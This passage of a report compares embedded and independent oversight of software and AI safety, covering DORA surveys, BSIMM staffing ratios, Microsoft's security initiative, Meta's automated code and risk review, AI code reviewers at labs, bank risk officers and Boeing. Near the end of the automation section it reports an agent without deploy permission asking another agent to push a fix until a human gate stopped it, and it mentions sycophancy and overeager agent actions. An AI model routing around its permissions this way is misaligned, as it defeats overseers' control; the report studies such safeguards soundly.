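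Ahlawat and colleagues suggest that companies with a bias test in their A/B testing system could count how often an update fails the test and somebody approves it anyway. A lab could do the same for its safety tests, starting well before it moved a team and continuing for a year afterwards. It would have to keep the tests and thresholds the same, because a looser threshold would also reduce the number of overrides.

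## Does moving security into product teams work in other companies?

Software companies began spreading security work among their developers years before the frontier labs reorganised their safety staff, so they should have the before-and-after counts that AI safety research lacks, but few seem to have published any. A large survey links approval by outside bodies to poor software delivery and found no sign that it prevents failed releases. In a long-running study of security programmes, companies recruited developers to help with security but kept their checkpoints. Microsoft has placed deputy security chiefs in its engineering divisions and reports progress. Almost none of this evidence measures whether products became harder to attack, and most of it comes from companies that sell software or security services.

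### Approval by outside bodies

The main statistical evidence against outside approval comes from DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* (2019). DORA is a Google research programme that surveys people who build and run software, and almost 1,000 of them took part that year. It judged their teams on four measures:

- how often the team releases code;
- how long a finished change takes to reach users;
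- how quickly the team restores service after a failure;
- what share of its changes fail, meaning that they degrade the service and somebody has to repair or withdraw them.

DORA sorted the respondents into four groups by their answers. The low performers, 12% of the sample, typically released code between once a month and once every six months, and 46–60% of their changes failed. In the other three groups, the typical failure rate was 15% or less.

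DORA also asked whether significant changes needed approval from an external body, such as a senior manager or a change advisory board (a committee that approves changes to live systems). Respondents whose organisations had such a process were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers. DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes, although supporters of such boards say they make releases more stable. Its data instead supported the explanation that extra approvals slow teams down, so teams save up changes for larger, less frequent releases, which fail more often.

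The 2.6-fold difference is less decisive than it sounds. If three in ten respondents had an outside approval process, about 21% of that group would be low performers, compared with 8% of the other respondents. Nearly four fifths of those with outside approval would therefore not be low performers.

Some of the damage may come from confusion about the approval process. People who clearly understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times as likely to be in the top group. A company could make the process clearer without moving any staff by publishing the steps and how long they take.

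DORA recommends that a colleague on the same team approve each change during development, with automated tests to catch errors early. It agrees that no one person should control a change from start to finish. It thinks the boards should still help teams improve their processes and weigh in on major business decisions, such as whether to accept more risk to launch sooner. Whether to release a frontier model is that kind of decision, so a lab could accept DORA's objection to outsiders approving every significant change and still keep a launch gate for new models.

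### Why the association doesn't prove cause

DORA writes as if approval boards cause poor performance, but a survey that compares different organisations at one time can't establish that. DORA also observes that organisations often respond to release problems by adding approvals, which would produce an association between approvals and poor performance even if the approvals did no harm.

Company size is another possible explanation. Organisations with more than 5,000 employees performed worse in the survey, which DORA attributed to heavy processes and to tightly coupled systems, in which a change to one part can break another. A large bank with old, tightly coupled software might well have both an approval board and frequent failures, and abolishing the board would not fix the software. A better test would compare teams whose company dropped its board with similar teams that kept theirs,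 following both from before the change until about a year after it.

DORA also measured the wrong thing for security. A flaw that lets an attacker read customers' files doesn't degrade the service, so it may never count as a failed change. If a reviewer spends a week finding the flaw, DORA's measures include the week's delay but not the benefit. Only 1% of the respondents worked in information security.

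DORA's best teams also restored service in less than an hour, so it made sense for them to release quickly and fix mistakes afterwards. A lab can withdraw a faulty model from its own servers about as quickly, but it can't recover weights that a thief has copied. The findings therefore apply best to small changes that a team can reverse.

### What champions and embedded engineers do

Much of what is known about how companies organise security work comes from the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), a study that began in 2008. Assessors interview staff at each company and record which of about 120 security activities it carries out. Every company in the study has a software security group, made up of the specialists who run its software security programme. The group may sit at headquarters, or its members may be spread across headquarters, engineering and other departments, as *Exploring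 the Shift* describes.

According to Synopsys, the software company that used to publish BSIMM, embedded security engineers may build security features or write the code that packages and deploys the product. Security champions keep their ordinary jobs, usually as developers, testers or architects, and don't belong to the security group. Some companies choose one or two for each product group, while others choose them to cover particular technologies or regions.

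Suppose a team wants to let users upload files. At the planning meeting, the champion asks who will be able to open the files and whether they could contain malicious code. An embedded engineer might write the code that inspects each file. If a scanning tool finds a fault, the champion adds it to the team's usual bug list, where the people who fix bugs will see it. If the design still looks risky, the champion asks the security group to review it.

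*Building Security In Maturity Model* (McGraw and Chess, 2009) describes security groups that hold office hours, perhaps one afternoon a week, when any developer can bring a question to a senior member.

Champions hear about plans early because they help make them. But they have no more authority than their colleagues, and their manager decides how much time they can spend on security. They are in much the same position as the volunteers in the responsible AI studies, who did ethics work on top of their official jobs. An embedded specialist at least works on security full-time, but may also report to the head of the product.

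### One specialist per 100 developers

A common rule of thumb is one application security engineer for every 100 developers. The figure appears to come from the first BSIMM study, which covered nine large companies, among them Google, Microsoft and Wells Fargo. McGraw and Chess reported that the average security group was 1% the size of the company's development staff. Sammy Migues, who created the model with them, gave the ratio as "a little under 100:1" on a mailing list (Migues (2009), in *Positive impact of an SSG*), but he was counting testers as well as developers.

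Even for those nine companies, the figure depends on how one calculates it. Their security groups averaged 41 members and the companies averaged 7,750 developers, or one specialist per 189 developers. McGraw and Chess presumably averaged the nine companies' separate percentages, so a small company with a relatively large group counted as much as a company with 30,000 developers.

ABC News then presented the average as advice. Its article *New Site Defines Best Practices For Software Security* opened by asking how many security officers a company should have for each developer and answered "one for every 100", although it also explained that the project was not meant as a how-to guide.

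Pravir Chandra, who had worked on a competing model, objected at the time to basing guidance on nine huge companies that spent more on security than anyone else. He thought a dedicated security group wasn't cost-effective for 95% of the organisations that write software. Migues disagreed but also said BSIMM recorded what companies were doing, not what others should do.

Later editions of BSIMM gave different ratios:

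- two specialists per 100 developers in 2011, according to Global Security Mag's *BSIMM3 Release Doubles Software Security Measurement Data and Includes Measurements Over Time*;
- 1.4 per 100 in 2013, according to ADTmag's *BSIMM V Released* (2013);
- one per 73 developers, or again about 1.4 per 100, in 2019, according to Security Boulevard's *[Infographic] BSIMM10 by the numbers* (2019).

Black Duck's *BSIMM14 Report* (2023) covers 130 companies with about 3,600 security group members, 7,500 security champions and 270,000 developers, or one group member per 75 developers and one champion per 36. According to Digital IT News' *Black Duck Releases BSIMM16 on AI and Compliance Shifts in AppSec*, the latest edition, BSIMM16, covers 111 companies and 223,700 developers.

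The ratio has been fairly steady since 2013, but that doesn't show it is adequate, because companies may be copying one another or spending what they can afford. The ratio also doesn't account for what the developers are building. A team working on a payment system needs more security help than one working on a staff lunch menu.

Based on the 2023 figures, a typical company with 800 developers would have about 11 specialists and 22 champions. If the developers worked in 20 product teams, each team could have one champion but only about half a specialist. For most companies, then, moving security into product teams must largely mean recruiting champions. The earlier arithmetic on review teams suggests that splitting up the 11 specialists would also lengthen their queues.

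### What the studies measured

*Infiltrating Security into Development* (Weir, Migues and colleagues, 2021), the main peer-reviewed analysis of BSIMM, covers 322 assessments of 211 companies over 12 years. The median company had 800 developers and a security group of six. The paper focuses on 43 activities that development teams do themselves, such as using scanning tools and reviewing code.

Development teams' use of these activities didn't grow consistently until 2015. Over the next five years, their use of activities that prevent vulnerabilities roughly doubled, and their use of those that detect vulnerabilities rose by about 30%. Weir and colleagues also concluded that security specialists were doing less policing. Three of the five activities that companies dropped most often were ones that security groups had enforced on developers.

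That conclusion is less certain than the growth figures. One of the three dropped activities, compulsory code review for all projects, was also among the five that companies adopted most often (20% adopted it and 13% dropped it). Companies have also kept their gates. In Black Duck's 2023 data, security checkpoints were the most common of all 126 activities, at 91% of companies, and a growing number enforced them and tracked exceptions. Many companies evidently have both champions and checkpoints, so they don't treat embedding security in product teams as a replacement for a gate.

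BSIMM records which security activities companies carry out, so a company gets credit for reviewing code whether or not its reviewers find anything. When Synopsys says that the decision to run a champions programme has "a measurable impact", the impact is a longer list of activities, which doesn't necessarily mean safer software. Every participant has a security group, so the data can't be used to compare companies with and without one. Two of the four researchers worked at Synopsys, and confidentiality agreements prevent them from sharing the data.

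Migues's one financial result came from the security chief of DTCC, a financial services company and one of the original nine, who credited early security controls with saving nearly $2 million on $150 million of development spending, or about 1.3%. Chandra replied that the controls seemed to deserve the credit, whichever team ran them. Migues answered that in all nine companies the controls had come from an established security group. They disagreed about whether structure matters as long as the work gets done, and comparing the nine companies couldn't settle this because they all had the same structure.

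TechBeacon's *Build in app sec like a pro* includes a much larger claim. Larry Maccherone, a security practitioner, says his research found an integrated approach six times as effective as a separate security group at producing products without vulnerabilities. That figure depends on how he chose the teams and counted the vulnerabilities. Teams that volunteer for a new approach are often better to begin with, so his result still needs to be tested in a controlled comparison.

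Studies that Weir and colleagues cite come closer to measuring harm. Kwon and Johnson analysed data from 2,386 healthcare organisations and found that security spending before an incident was associated with fewer failures, and longer intervals before the next breach, than spending after one. But in a game-theory model by Barth and colleagues, a defender who reacts to attacks can do about as well as one who prepares in advance, provided the defender learns from all past attacks and doesn't overreact to the latest. That learning would come too late for a lab that lost its model weights in the first attack.

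Both studies are about when a company acts, and a central team can act early too. A survey by Such and colleagues, with 115 responses and 14 interviews, suggests that companies need both early and late checks. The three most cost-effective techniques in the survey were architecture reviews, vulnerability scans and penetration tests (simulated attacks). Architecture reviews are cheapest to act on before the system is built, while scans and penetration tests mostly need a running system.

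### Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft provides the most detailed recent example of a large company putting security leaders into its product divisions. In 2023, hackers linked to China broke into its email service and read the mail of senior US officials. Microsoft started its Secure Future Initiative that November. In 2024, the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. In May 2024, chief executive Satya Nadella made security the company's top priority.

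Microsoft appointed 13 deputy chief information security officers (CISOs) under the new structure described in its *SFI September 2024 progress report* (2024). Some cover an engineering division and report within it, while others cover a company-wide security function and report to the CISO. Their areas include Threat Landscape and Regulated Industries as well as Azure and Gaming, although Cybersecurity Dive described all 13 as responsible for product segments.

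Microsoft's CISO and deputies form a council responsible for the company's overall cyber risk. The council reports to the CISO, who reports to senior leadership and the board. A deputy in a product division has a manager there but can also reach senior leadership through the council. At Alder, the invented lab, safety engineers also worked inside the product organisation, but the head of product had no say over their pay. Microsoft's divisional deputies have no such formal protection. They are accountable for risk in their divisions, but that doesn't by itself give them the power to stop a release.

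Microsoft's CISO also reports to a product executive, the executive vice-president of Cloud + AI, according to the *Cybersecurity* section of its annual filing for fiscal 2025. The CISO briefs the board directly in cybersecurity reviews at least once a quarter. Microsoft thus responded to a weak security culture by bringing security closer to the people who run its products and increasing board oversight.

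By April 2025, Microsoft had 14 deputies, and it said all of them had listed and ranked the security risks in their areas. The company added three more deputy functions that year, according to its *Securing our future* (2025).

Microsoft supplies all the results. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), published in July, includes these:

- sign-in methods that resist phishing protect 99.97% of the company's combinations of user and device;
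- it has revoked public access to more than 732,000 resources;
- it has removed 1.4 million unused apps, up from 730,000 in September 2024;
- its default settings stop 83% of its software pipelines from fetching packages from unapproved sources.

If the figures are right, these are real improvements, because attackers can get in through a forgotten app or an exposed resource. But the figures measure the defences Microsoft has installed, not how many attacks succeeded. Several are also hard to judge without a total, and removing 1.4 million apps is less impressive if staff and automated systems create new ones almost as fast.

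Progress towards the initiative's own goals has been slower. According to Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), three objectives have reached their target, three are nearly complete and twelve have made significant progress. The initiative had 28 objectives in April 2025. If it still has 28, the other ten are in none of these categories more than two and a half years after it began. Microsoft has warned that some standards will never reach 100%, because the systems they apply to keep changing.

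The deputies may not be the cause of whatever has improved, because Microsoft also put the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers on urgent security work, out of a workforce of more than 100,000 engineers, product managers and designers. It tied senior executives' pay to security and made security part of every employee's performance review. A central security department might have produced similar figures with that much labour and money.

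According to the 2024 report, Microsoft found that developers tend to work around security requirements that make them less productive. It therefore builds what it calls paved paths, which are ready-made tools and settings that are both secure and convenient, and makes some of them compulsory. A central team can build these for everyone, but it needs to know the developers' work well enough to make them convenient.

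### Does the security chief's reporting line predict breaches?

The DORA, BSIMM and Microsoft figures don't show whether moving security into product teams works, because none of them compares breaches at companies with different reporting lines. Breach counts alone would also be misleading. Companies often reorganise security after an attack, as Microsoft did, so those with the worst records might have the best-placed security chiefs. A chief with direct access to the board may also find and disclose more intrusions, and large companies attract more attackers whoever their security chief reports to.

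A fairer study would start with companies that changed the reporting line for reasons unrelated to security, such as a retirement or a merger. It would compare their breaches before and after the change with those of similar companies that changed nothing. It would also need to count intrusions that outsiders discovered, not only those the companies noticed. Serious breaches are rare at any one company, so the study would need hundreds of companies or many years of data. Even then, the reporting line would be a crude measure, because a CISO who reports to a supportive head of engineering may get more done than one who reports to a chief executive with no time to listen.

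### How AI-written code changes the review load

AI coding tools add to the work of everyone who checks code, whichever team they are on. In DORA's 2024 survey, each 25% increase in the use of AI went with a 1.5% fall in the amount of work teams delivered and a 7.2% fall in delivery stability, according to *AI Impact Brief*, a marketing page that repeats DORA's figures. Laura Tacho, quoted on the page, attributes the risk to larger batches of code rather than bad code. Larger batches were also DORA's 2019 explanation for why slow approvals lead to failures, but here the batches grow because code has become easy to write.

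A year later, DeBellis, Storer and colleagues (2025) drew on nearly 5,000 survey responses and more than 100 hours of qualitative data for the *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report*. They describe AI as an amplifier that makes well-run organisations better and badly run ones worse. Harvey (2025) reports in *DORA 2025* that teams that used AI more now delivered more, but their releases were still often less stable. Harvey told TechTarget that the instability was unsurprising, because companies always feel pressure to move faster and "stability kind of comes second".

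Google runs DORA and sells AI coding tools, so it had little reason to exaggerate the tools' drawbacks. However, the findings are associations from a survey, with the same weaknesses as the 2019 result on approval boards. They are also ageing, because the survey for Google's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) ran in June and July 2025 and coding models have improved a great deal since.

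Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* gives some indication of how much code each reviewer has to read, which surveys of delivery don't measure. In the company's own records of developers' work, developers with AI assistants completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more pull requests (proposed code changes, which a colleague normally checks first), while their organisations' delivery measures stayed flat. Faros AI sells software that measures engineering teams and benefits from finding problems that managers need to measure, so its figures need independent confirmation.

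If they are roughly right, reviewers have about twice as many changes to check and, with the same hours, half as long to spend on each. Some changes may be smaller than before, since pull requests rose much faster than completed tasks, but a reviewer still has to work out what each one does and what it might break.

Embedding doesn't remove this load. A champion who knows the product may check a change faster than an outsider, but champions also use AI assistants and have extra code of their own to review. Black Duck reports that companies in the latest BSIMM are extending their existing design reviews, policies and risk assessments to AI-generated code, which gives reviewers more to check.

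Staffing ratios don't account for how many changes each developer merges. In 2023, a security specialist supported 75 developers on average. If each of those developers now merges 98% more changes, the specialist faces about as many changes as 149 developers would have produced before, even though the ratio is still one to 75.

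## Can automated checks take the place of human reviewers?

Automated checks have already replaced human reviewers for many routine code changes. At Meta and Anthropic, software approves some code that no colleague has read, and Meta has also automated much of the review of new product features. The published results for code are good, but they come mostly from changes that already looked safe. For product risks, Meta reports better outcomes but gives no error rates. Automation can help review keep up with releases, but it doesn't by itself stop the number of harmful changes from growing as the total number of changes grows.

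### Sorting changes by risk

The usual design has four steps:

1. Software, or the product team, sorts each change by how much harm it could do.
2. Software runs a standard set of tests on every change.
3. A low-risk change that passes the tests goes out without a person looking at it.
4. Everything else goes to a human reviewer.

A new button colour might pass automated checks and be released within minutes, while a feature that lets strangers message teenagers would wait for a specialist to review it. People still decide what counts as low risk, which tests to run and how to handle cases that fit no category.

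An automated check's threshold can matter more than the quality of its software. Meta's advertising system blocked an ad only when it estimated the chance of fraud at 95% or higher, according to the OECD's *Meta's AI Ad Systems Enable Widespread Scam and Illegal Ads* (2025). Suppose such a system correctly estimates an 80% chance of fraud for each of 100 ads. It will run all 100, including about 80 fraudulent ones, and would need a lower threshold rather than better software to block them.

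### Meta's product reviews

Meta's risk assessors used to have to approve a new feature before it could reach billions of users. In *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, Allyn and Bond (2025) reported for NPR that, according to internal documents, Meta planned to automate up to 90% of risk assessments. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases gets an "instant decision", which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team then confirms that it has met the requirements. Human review was no longer the default, though projects with new risks might still get one if the product team chose to. Meta was considering the same process for AI safety and risks to young people. Its Irish headquarters would still make decisions about users in the EU.

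Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that it audits them. Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, went further, saying that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta", according to IAPP's *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*. He said that people write rules in advance, for example on deleting data, and software then applies them. Anything the software flags, or that the rules don't cover, goes to a person.

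Both accounts can be accurate, since people can write every rule without ever looking at a particular product. The questionnaire is the weak point, because the software can flag only what the team discloses in it. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts, and that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises". Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. eMarketer, citing The Information, wrote that Meta's privacy teams might also lose their authority over decisions to delay launches.

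Meta responded to at least part of the work saved by automation by cutting jobs, although a common argument for automation is that it frees experts for harder cases. In October 2025 it cut more than 100 risk staff, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025). Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* reports that Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for product, told employees that "we don't need as many roles in some areas as we once did". People would still review high-risk or novel products and audit the low-risk decisions afterwards.

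Protti (2026), in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, gave Meta's fullest public account the following March. AI now usually does the first pass and experts check its work. The system also scans product proposals and suggests fixes while developers are still writing the code, before many human reviewers would get involved. Protti wrote of "dramatically better outcomes" but published no count of the risks that the old and new processes missed. Meta carries out tens of thousands of reviews a year. If it automated 90% of 20,000 annual reviews and got 1% of those wrong, it would make 180 wrong decisions. Meta presumably knows the real rate from its audits.

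### Meta's code reviews

Meta has been much more open about how it checks code. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe a system called RADAR. Meta introduced it because AI tools had increased the number of code changes, and reviewers were getting to a shrinking share of them within 24 hours. A typical change written by an AI tool goes through these steps:

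1. RADAR excludes code that always needs a person, such as code covered by US financial-reporting law.
2. A machine-learning model scores how likely the change is to cause a failure in a live product. Only the safest 20% of changes go on, or the safest 50% if the tool has a good record on that type of task.
3. A language model reads the change and must class every edit as safe, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.
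4. After a delay, during which a person can still reject it, the change joins the codebase.

A change that fails any step goes to a human reviewer. The default is stricter for code written by people, and only the safest 5% of those changes qualify to skip human review.

RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them (62%). Compared with other changes, the ones it reviewed caused live incidents at a fiftieth of the rate, and developers reversed them at a third of the rate.

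Much of that difference could come from the sorting. Adams and colleagues give the example of a risk score that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The flagged changes would then cause incidents at 13.5 times the rate of the rest, whoever reviewed them. The low incident rate is good evidence that Meta can pick out safe changes. To find out whether software reviews those changes as well as people do, Meta would have to assign them at random to software or human review, which it hasn't done.

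Meta also relaxed one threshold, from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues write that safety didn't get worse, but they don't give separate incident rates for before and after Meta relaxed it. The time saved is uncertain too. They report that median review time was 35% lower than for human-reviewed changes, which is plausible. They also report that the median time to finish a change was over 330% lower, which is impossible because a time can't fall by more than 100%. They may mean that human-reviewed changes took several times as long.

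### AI reviewers at the frontier labs

When Anthropic first offered its automated code reviewer to customers in March 2026, it left the approval of code changes to people. The company was already using the system on nearly all of its own code changes. The share of changes that received substantive comments had risen from 16% to 54%, and engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect, according to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*. Reviews took about 20 minutes on average.

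By October, the team that builds Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, was using a classifier to decide whether a change needed approval from two people, one or none. Some parts of the code always need a person's approval. Wang (2026) reports in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that merged changes more than doubled between June and September, while the share the team had to reverse fell by more than 40%. The result is impressive, but if merged changes had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would have reversed 20% more changes in total.

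In November, Anthropic launched Claude Ship, a service whose agents can approve customers' code changes. The company warned that the service may "miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues" (Kobie, 2026, *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*). Customers can write a policy that sets how many people must approve a change and where Claude may approve it (Anthropic, *Claude Approvals*).

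Labs publish more about false alarms than about misses. The figure of less than 1% covers only the problems that the reviewer reported. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, gives something closer to a miss rate in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*. He estimates that the company's current automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The checks in place at the time missed those bugs, so catching a third is a real gain, but the other two thirds would presumably get through again.

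OpenAI chose to miss more bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy tool. A model reviews every code change at the company, and authors respond to 52.7% of its comments by changing the code, according to Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. They want the reviewer to comment when this sum is positive:

value of a comment = (chance it is right × cost saved) − cost of checking it − (chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm)

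Suppose checking a review comment takes half an hour and a false alarm wastes another hour. A comment with a 50% chance of being right about a bug that would waste one hour isn't worth making (0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.5 hours). If the bug would waste 1,000 hours, a comment with only a 1% chance of being right is worth making (10 − 0.5 − 0.99 = about 8.5 hours). A reviewer tuned for ordinary bugs is therefore badly tuned for catastrophic ones, where many false alarms are worth following up.

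OpenAI also uses a model to approve actions that its coding agents want to take outside their sandbox. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that agents stopped for human approval about 200 times less often, and that the model blocked 90.3% of overeager actions in tests.

Models also test other models before release. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios, according to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of the method. One model plays the user and invents the results of the tested model's actions, and another scores the tested model's behaviour on about 30 scales. Anthropic can repeat the audit for each release and compare the scores. In July 2026 Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on this audit, and in September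 it reported a slight regression for Mythos 5.1.

People still have to judge what a score means. One test of Mythos 5.1 measured whether a version without safety training could run an influence campaign, and the result fell in the range Anthropic associates with higher risk. But the test seemed to have become too easy, and its targets were simulated. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive.

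### What a 90% screen lets through

Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes, 20 of them harmful. An automated screen flags 90% of the harmful changes and 5% of the harmless ones. People then review every flagged change, and we assume they make no mistakes.

| | 1,000 changes | 10,000 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful changes | 20 | 200 |
| Harmful changes caught | 18 | 180 |
| Harmful changes that pass | 2 | 20 |
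| Harmless changes flagged | 49 | 490 |
| Total for people to review | 67 | 670 |

The screen saves a great deal of work. If the same people had no screen and could review only 1,000 changes, then at the higher volume 9,000 would go out unreviewed, about 180 of them harmful. With the screen, only 20 harmful changes get through. That is still ten times as many as before the volume rose, even though the screen catches the same share of them. To keep the number at two, it would have to catch 99% of harmful changes.

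Automation thus lets review keep up with releases in both time and coverage, but more problems will be missed unless the error rate falls as fast as the volume rises. How much harm the extra misses do depends on whether the company can reverse their effects.

Spot checks of the approved changes won't find many of the harmful ones. In the smaller case, the screen passes 933 changes, two of them harmful. A random sample of 50 has only about a 10% chance of including at least one of the two. Clinton's team instead samples more heavily where the risk is higher. It also tests new AI reviewers by trying to get malicious changes past them. This measures misses more directly because the team knows how many malicious changes it planted.

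### Why misses cluster

The example treats each miss as an independent accident. In practice, one cause can let many harmful changes through together.

Product teams' own answers are one such cause. If teams describe four of the 20 harmful changes as harmless, and the screen relies on what they write, it will catch about 14 of the other 16. About six will then get through instead of two, even if every team answered honestly. RADAR is less exposed to this because it scores the code itself. However, Meta lets each of its organisations set its own thresholds, and one has effectively switched off the risk score for changes written by bots. At Anthropic, product teams can approve their own project's security review if Claude rates the launch as low-risk. Claude can look up past decisions and related systems, which may reveal a risk the team left out.

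A second automated reviewer helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two reviewers each miss 10% of harmful changes and their mistakes are independent, both will miss 1%, or two of the 200 harmful changes. If they have identical blind spots, both will miss the same 20. Clinton argues that Anthropic's review agents don't share blind spots because each has a narrow task. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the pseudonymous developer paddo (2026) disagrees because every agent in the Claude Code team's process is Claude. In paddo's own logs, another company's model found a serious bug in 29 of 51 reviews of changes that Claude had already reviewed. These numbers are rough because the serious bugs came from only about ten changes, and some may have entered the code between the two reviews. They suggest that a different model is worth adding, but they don't show how much it would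 catch elsewhere.

More rounds of automated review don't necessarily help either. One change to Claude Code went through more than 50 rounds overnight, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). The team now stops the reviewer after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change.

New kinds of harm are harder to screen for because the tests are based on known problems. OpenAI's automated tests missed the sycophancy of the GPT-4o update. *Bandits for Online Calibration* describes a related difficulty in Meta's content moderation system, where the kinds of rule-breaking content change over time, and so does the reliability of the models that detect them.

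Clinton describes an Anthropic agent that could diagnose faults and propose repairs but had no permission to deploy them. After a model upgrade, it contacted another Claude agent on Slack, unprompted, and asked it to push a fix. A human review gate stopped the fix. The gate applied to the deployment itself, so it didn't depend on anyone having predicted that one agent would ask another for help.

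## What does independence achieve in other high-risk industries?

Banks with strong risk managers tended to lose less during the 2007–2008 financial crisis, but when a law forced banks to appoint risk officers, the appointments had no measurable effect. After the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners and the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, investigators found that people responsible for safety depended on the organisation they were checking. The US drug regulator is independent and can veto a drug, but researchers outside the agency mostly think it makes worse decisions when a deadline is near. Its own staff disagree. Only the banking studies compare many organisations with different structures.

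### Risk officers in banks

Banks earn money by taking risks, but employees who lend and trade can profit from taking more risk than the bank can bear. Risk managers, the second line in the three lines model, are meant to restrain them. Many people blamed the financial crisis partly on failures of risk management, and *The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance* (Ellul, 2015) reviews the research that followed.

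*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012; published in a journal in 2013) tested whether US banks with strong, independent risk management took fewer dangerous risks. It scored each bank on six measures. Four concern the chief risk officer (CRO), the executive who oversees the bank's risk-taking: whether the bank has one, whether the CRO is an executive officer, whether the CRO is among the bank's five best-paid people, and how the CRO's pay compares with the chief executive's. The other two measure the experience and activity of the board committee that oversees risk. The paper combined the six measures into an index, weighting them to capture as much of the variation among banks as possible.

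The main outcome was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's shares on their worst 5% of trading days in a year. A bank whose shares fell by an average of 6% on those 12 or 13 days had a tail risk of 6%.

Banks that scored higher before the crisis had lower tail risk during it, fewer bad loans and better returns. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year went with lower tail risk and higher profits in the next. Ellul and Yerramilli's 2010 draft covered only 74 banks, but they were large.

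The index mostly measures independence through rank and pay. That is reasonable, because a bank that pays its chief risk officer like a senior executive probably expects other executives to listen to that officer. But a well-paid risk officer can still depend on the chief executive for that pay. Only an alternative version of the index, described in Ellul and Yerramilli's appendix, includes whether risk managers report to the board.

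Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, compared up to 372 US banks in 2007 and 2008 and found that those whose chief risk officer reported to the board performed better than others. They measured performance mainly by the return from buying a bank's shares and holding them through the crisis. Having a board risk committee made no difference, according to a later summary by economists at the Cleveland Fed and three universities.

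Both findings may reflect how cautious the banks already were. Directors who dislike risk may turn down risky mortgages and also hire a senior risk officer and ask for regular reports. If their bank then does well in a crisis, it might have done just as well without the risk officer. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to address this by accounting for each bank's past risk and by using changes in the scores of similar banks, which are less likely to reflect one bank's own caution. These methods reduce the problem, but similar banks may all become cautious at once for the same reason.

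A change in the law offered a better test. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required publicly traded US banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a CRO as well. The CRO had to report to both the chief executive and the committee. Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, followed 94 banks from 2005 to 2015 and tested the effect in two ways:

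- They took banks that the law forced to add a committee or a CRO, and compared the change in their risk with the change at banks that already had one.
- They compared banks just above each size threshold with banks just below it that had not made the change.

Neither comparison showed that a committee or a CRO reduced risk. The first gave weak evidence that adding a CRO increased it. Banks became less risky after the law passed, but the committees and CROs don't seem to have been the reason. Other parts of the law may have helped, and the years before it included the crisis, when bank shares were unusually volatile.

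| Study | How it measured risk oversight | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ellul and Yerramilli | Rank and pay of the CRO; experience and activity of the board's risk committee | Higher scores went with lower tail risk |
| Aebi and colleagues | Whether the CRO reported to the board | Reporting to the board went with better returns in the crisis |
| Balasubramanyan and colleagues | Whether a bank had a CRO or a board risk committee | No reduction in risk when the law required them |

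These results are compatible. Balasubramanyan and colleagues counted any executive with "risk" in the job title, because public documents didn't show whether that person had the right experience or reported to the committee. Ellul and Yerramilli used a looser definition of a CRO, and by 2008 every bank in their sample had one. The differences between banks in the crisis therefore came from the officer's standing and the committee, not from the existence of the post. A bank that appoints a risk officer only because the law requires it can easily give that officer no power.

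Some researchers suspect that hiring a chief risk officer (CRO) can lead banks to take more risk. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, cited by Balasubramanyan and colleagues, found that banks that hired a CRO between 1995 and 2010 went on to use more derivatives. Pernell and her co-authors attribute this to moral licensing, in which people who have done something responsible feel free to take more risks.

The banking research is a reason to look past job titles at AI companies. An index like Ellul and Yerramilli's would probably have given Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer a high score for rank in 2024, when a co-founder took the post, without lowering his score for helping to lead the research he was checking. The outcome measure applies less well to AI companies, because a bank's share price reacts daily to the risks investors can see, while nothing comparable records how close a lab came to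 a catastrophe.

### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

Boeing is a test case for deeply embedded safety review. Stars and Stripes (2021) reported that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, doesn't have enough staff to review every new Boeing design in full, so it relies on Boeing employees to do much of the work. Boeing has about 1,000 of these employees, known as unit members, according to AVweb's *Report Raps Boeing Internal Safety Oversight*. They check and approve designs and aircraft on the FAA's behalf, but Boeing pays them and makes the decisions about their careers.

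Unit members have the usual advantages of embedded staff, such as knowing the product well and hearing about problems early. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General notes that the FAA has historically had an excellent safety record, and for much of that time the agency delegated work to manufacturers.

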